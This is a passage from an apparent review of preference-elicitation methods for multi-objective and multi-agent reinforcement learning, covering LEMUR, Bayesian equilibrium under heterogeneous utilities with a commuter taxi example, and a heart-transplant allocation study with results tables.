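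By default, each scripted teacher answered 3,900 questions. Performance improved as this number rose from 260 to 5,200, but the policies were adequate even at 260. The computer picked the pairs at random from recordings it had made before training began. Choosing pairs it was unsure about helped only modestly, and the length of the recordings mattered more than which ones it showed. The method still worked reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong, and when there were three or four teachers instead of two.

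On four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm, LEMUR came closest to the performance of an identical agent that could see the teachers' true utilities. Averaging the two teachers' rewards, or pooling their answers, led to almost no progress. That comparison somewhat favors LEMUR, because LEMUR was scored on the best of its six policies for each teacher, while these two methods had only one policy each. Compared with a method that also trained six, LEMUR covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs on one task and about the same on the other three.

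Two members of the research team then acted as human teachers. Each watched pairs of short videos and answered 200 questions in under half an hour. One teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and the other's produced a low crouch that covered less ground. Using both teachers' answers, LEMUR produced a gait in between. Adikari and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, since the teachers knew the method and had been told to disagree. At about nine seconds per question, answering the default 3,900 questions would take each teacher nearly ten hours.

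LEMUR is close to what a group of learning agents would need, but it has a person pick one of six policies, and the chosen policy will behave as it did in training. In a group, each user would pick a policy for one agent, and that policy's results would depend on what the other users picked.

### Agents that already know the weights

Some methods for separate utility functions start with known weights instead of asking users about them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, still describe this case as unsolved. In their system, a central program has access to every agent's weights during training and helps each agent learn how to respond to the others. The system aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy, given what it believes about the others' preferences.

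They state three theorems. If each agent knows only that the others' weights are equally likely to be anything, the idea of such an equilibrium doesn't apply. If the agents can see one another's weights, an equilibrium exists. Under the usual technical conditions, one also exists if each agent's weights follow from what it observes. For example, a traveller in a hurry cares most about arriving on time, while one who books weeks ahead cares most about the price. If the system knew the rule linking observations to weights, it wouldn't have to ask such users anything.

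The first theorem seems too strong, because a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is designed for agents that know how likely the others' preferences are but not what they are. The commuters provide a counterexample. Suppose each commuter's weight on cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each takes a taxi if their own weight is below some threshold *t*. Each then has a chance *t* of sharing, and the earlier formula for when a taxi is worthwhile gives

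$$t = \frac{20}{35-10t}, \quad \text{so} \quad t \approx 0.72$$

Neither commuter can do better by using another rule, so this is an equilibrium, but it isn't a very good one. Two commuters with weights of 0.75 will both take the train, although both would rather share a taxi. A commuter with a weight of 0.7 will take a taxi and end up paying for it alone 28% of the time.

The system could solve this by asking each user whether they prefer a shared taxi or the train, and telling both agents the answers. If both users say "taxi", each agent can infer that the other user's weight is below 0.8. At least 71% of such users would take a taxi even if they had to pay for it alone. With that chance of sharing, a taxi is the better choice for anybody with a weight below 0.72, which raises the chance to 90%. The same reasoning repeats until everybody below 0.8 takes a taxi, so sharing is the only equilibrium.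 If one user says "train" instead, the other's agent can tell that it shouldn't count on sharing. Neither user can gain by lying.

Knowing the exact weights would help less here than knowing only an upper bound. Two agents that know both weights are 0.7 can still get stuck choosing the train, as before. If they know only that both weights are below 0.8, neither can rule out that the other user would take a taxi regardless, and that possibility makes sharing the only stable choice.

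A system like Li and colleagues' would need two additions to ask users questions during training. It currently trains its agents on weights drawn from the whole range, so that they can handle any combination. It could instead draw weights only from the range that still fits the users' answers. It would also need a rule for choosing which user to ask, because one user's answer can change how much another user's preferences matter. In games where users' interests conflict more than the commuters' do, it would also have to handle false answers.

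### Forty questions about heart transplants

Researchers can also ask everybody first and optimise afterwards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) did this with 26 people from academic communities. Participants compared pairs of possible yearly results for the national system that allocates donor hearts in the US, on six objectives. For example, one option might give recipients more extra years of life and let more patients survive the wait, but give fewer hearts to people from poor areas. Participants could also say that the two were too close to call.

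Each question depends on the earlier answers. The computer first asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the centre of the region of weights that are still possible. If the result isn't precise enough, the computer takes a very large set of candidate weights, asks the participant to rank a small random sample by comparing pairs, and uses the ranking to discard candidates that can't be right. If the answers are correct and utility is linear, this method is guaranteed to get within a chosen distance of the participant's true weights.

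Learning a participant's weights took 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). That is about 1% of LEMUR's default, mainly because the objectives were already measurable and only six weights were missing. The average leaves out people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so it describes fairly patient users. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further random questions, or 80% excluding questions that participants found too close to call. Language models that also read the participants' written explanations predicted no better.

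Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights. Extra years of life got 0.37, surviving the first year on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance that hearts travel only 0.04. Participants differed a good deal: the standard deviation for waiting-list survival was 0.20. If everyone's weights are on the same scale, the average leads to the policy with the highest total utility. But averaging also rewards exaggeration, as with the labelers in the section on misstated preferences.

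Finally, they trained a policy on the averaged weights and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from 2019:

| | Current policy | Most life years first | Policy trained on the answers | Best possible with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra years of life per donor | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
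| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility, compared with the best possible | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The trained policy is far better than the current one by the participants' standards, but most of that gain doesn't depend on their answers. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years reaches 92% without using anyone's answers. The answers mainly helped disadvantaged patients, who got more transplants with little loss in years of life.

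The table also shows what can go wrong when the questions come first. Waiting-list survival had the second-highest weight, so participants must have thought about it a lot, and one question offered them a difference of 14 percentage points. But survival differs by only 0.3 points across the four policies, so its weight hardly matters. Asking during optimisation could have revealed this and left more questions for the objectives that the policies do affect. Zilberstein and colleagues used imaginary results so that the weights would stay useful if the supply of donors or the range of possible policies changed.

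### What is still missing

The four systems compare as follows:

| | Does it choose questions based on earlier answers? | Do answers shrink the search? | Can users' interests conflict? | Who answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | No, random pairs | No, they only change the rewards | No | Hand-written rules |
| Adikari and colleagues | No, random pairs | No, they only change the rewards | Yes, but with one learning agent | Scripts, and two of the researchers |
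| Li and colleagues | It asks none | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Zilberstein and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but only before optimisation starts | Yes, and it averages them | 26 people |

The statement by Felten and colleagues is therefore out of date for cooperative teams, which can now learn from a separate teacher for each agent while they train. It still holds for users with conflicting interests, because the system that asks people good questions has a single planner, and the system with several self-interested agents doesn't ask any.

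Combining these pieces would create a problem that doesn't arise in any of the four. While a group is learning, the result of one agent's policy keeps changing as the other agents change theirs. So the system, like a planner that is still testing its options, should record which results a user prefers rather than which policies, and use the answers to rule out weights. It should be much slower to rule out joint plans, because a plan that one agent would abandon today may become stable once the others have learned their parts.
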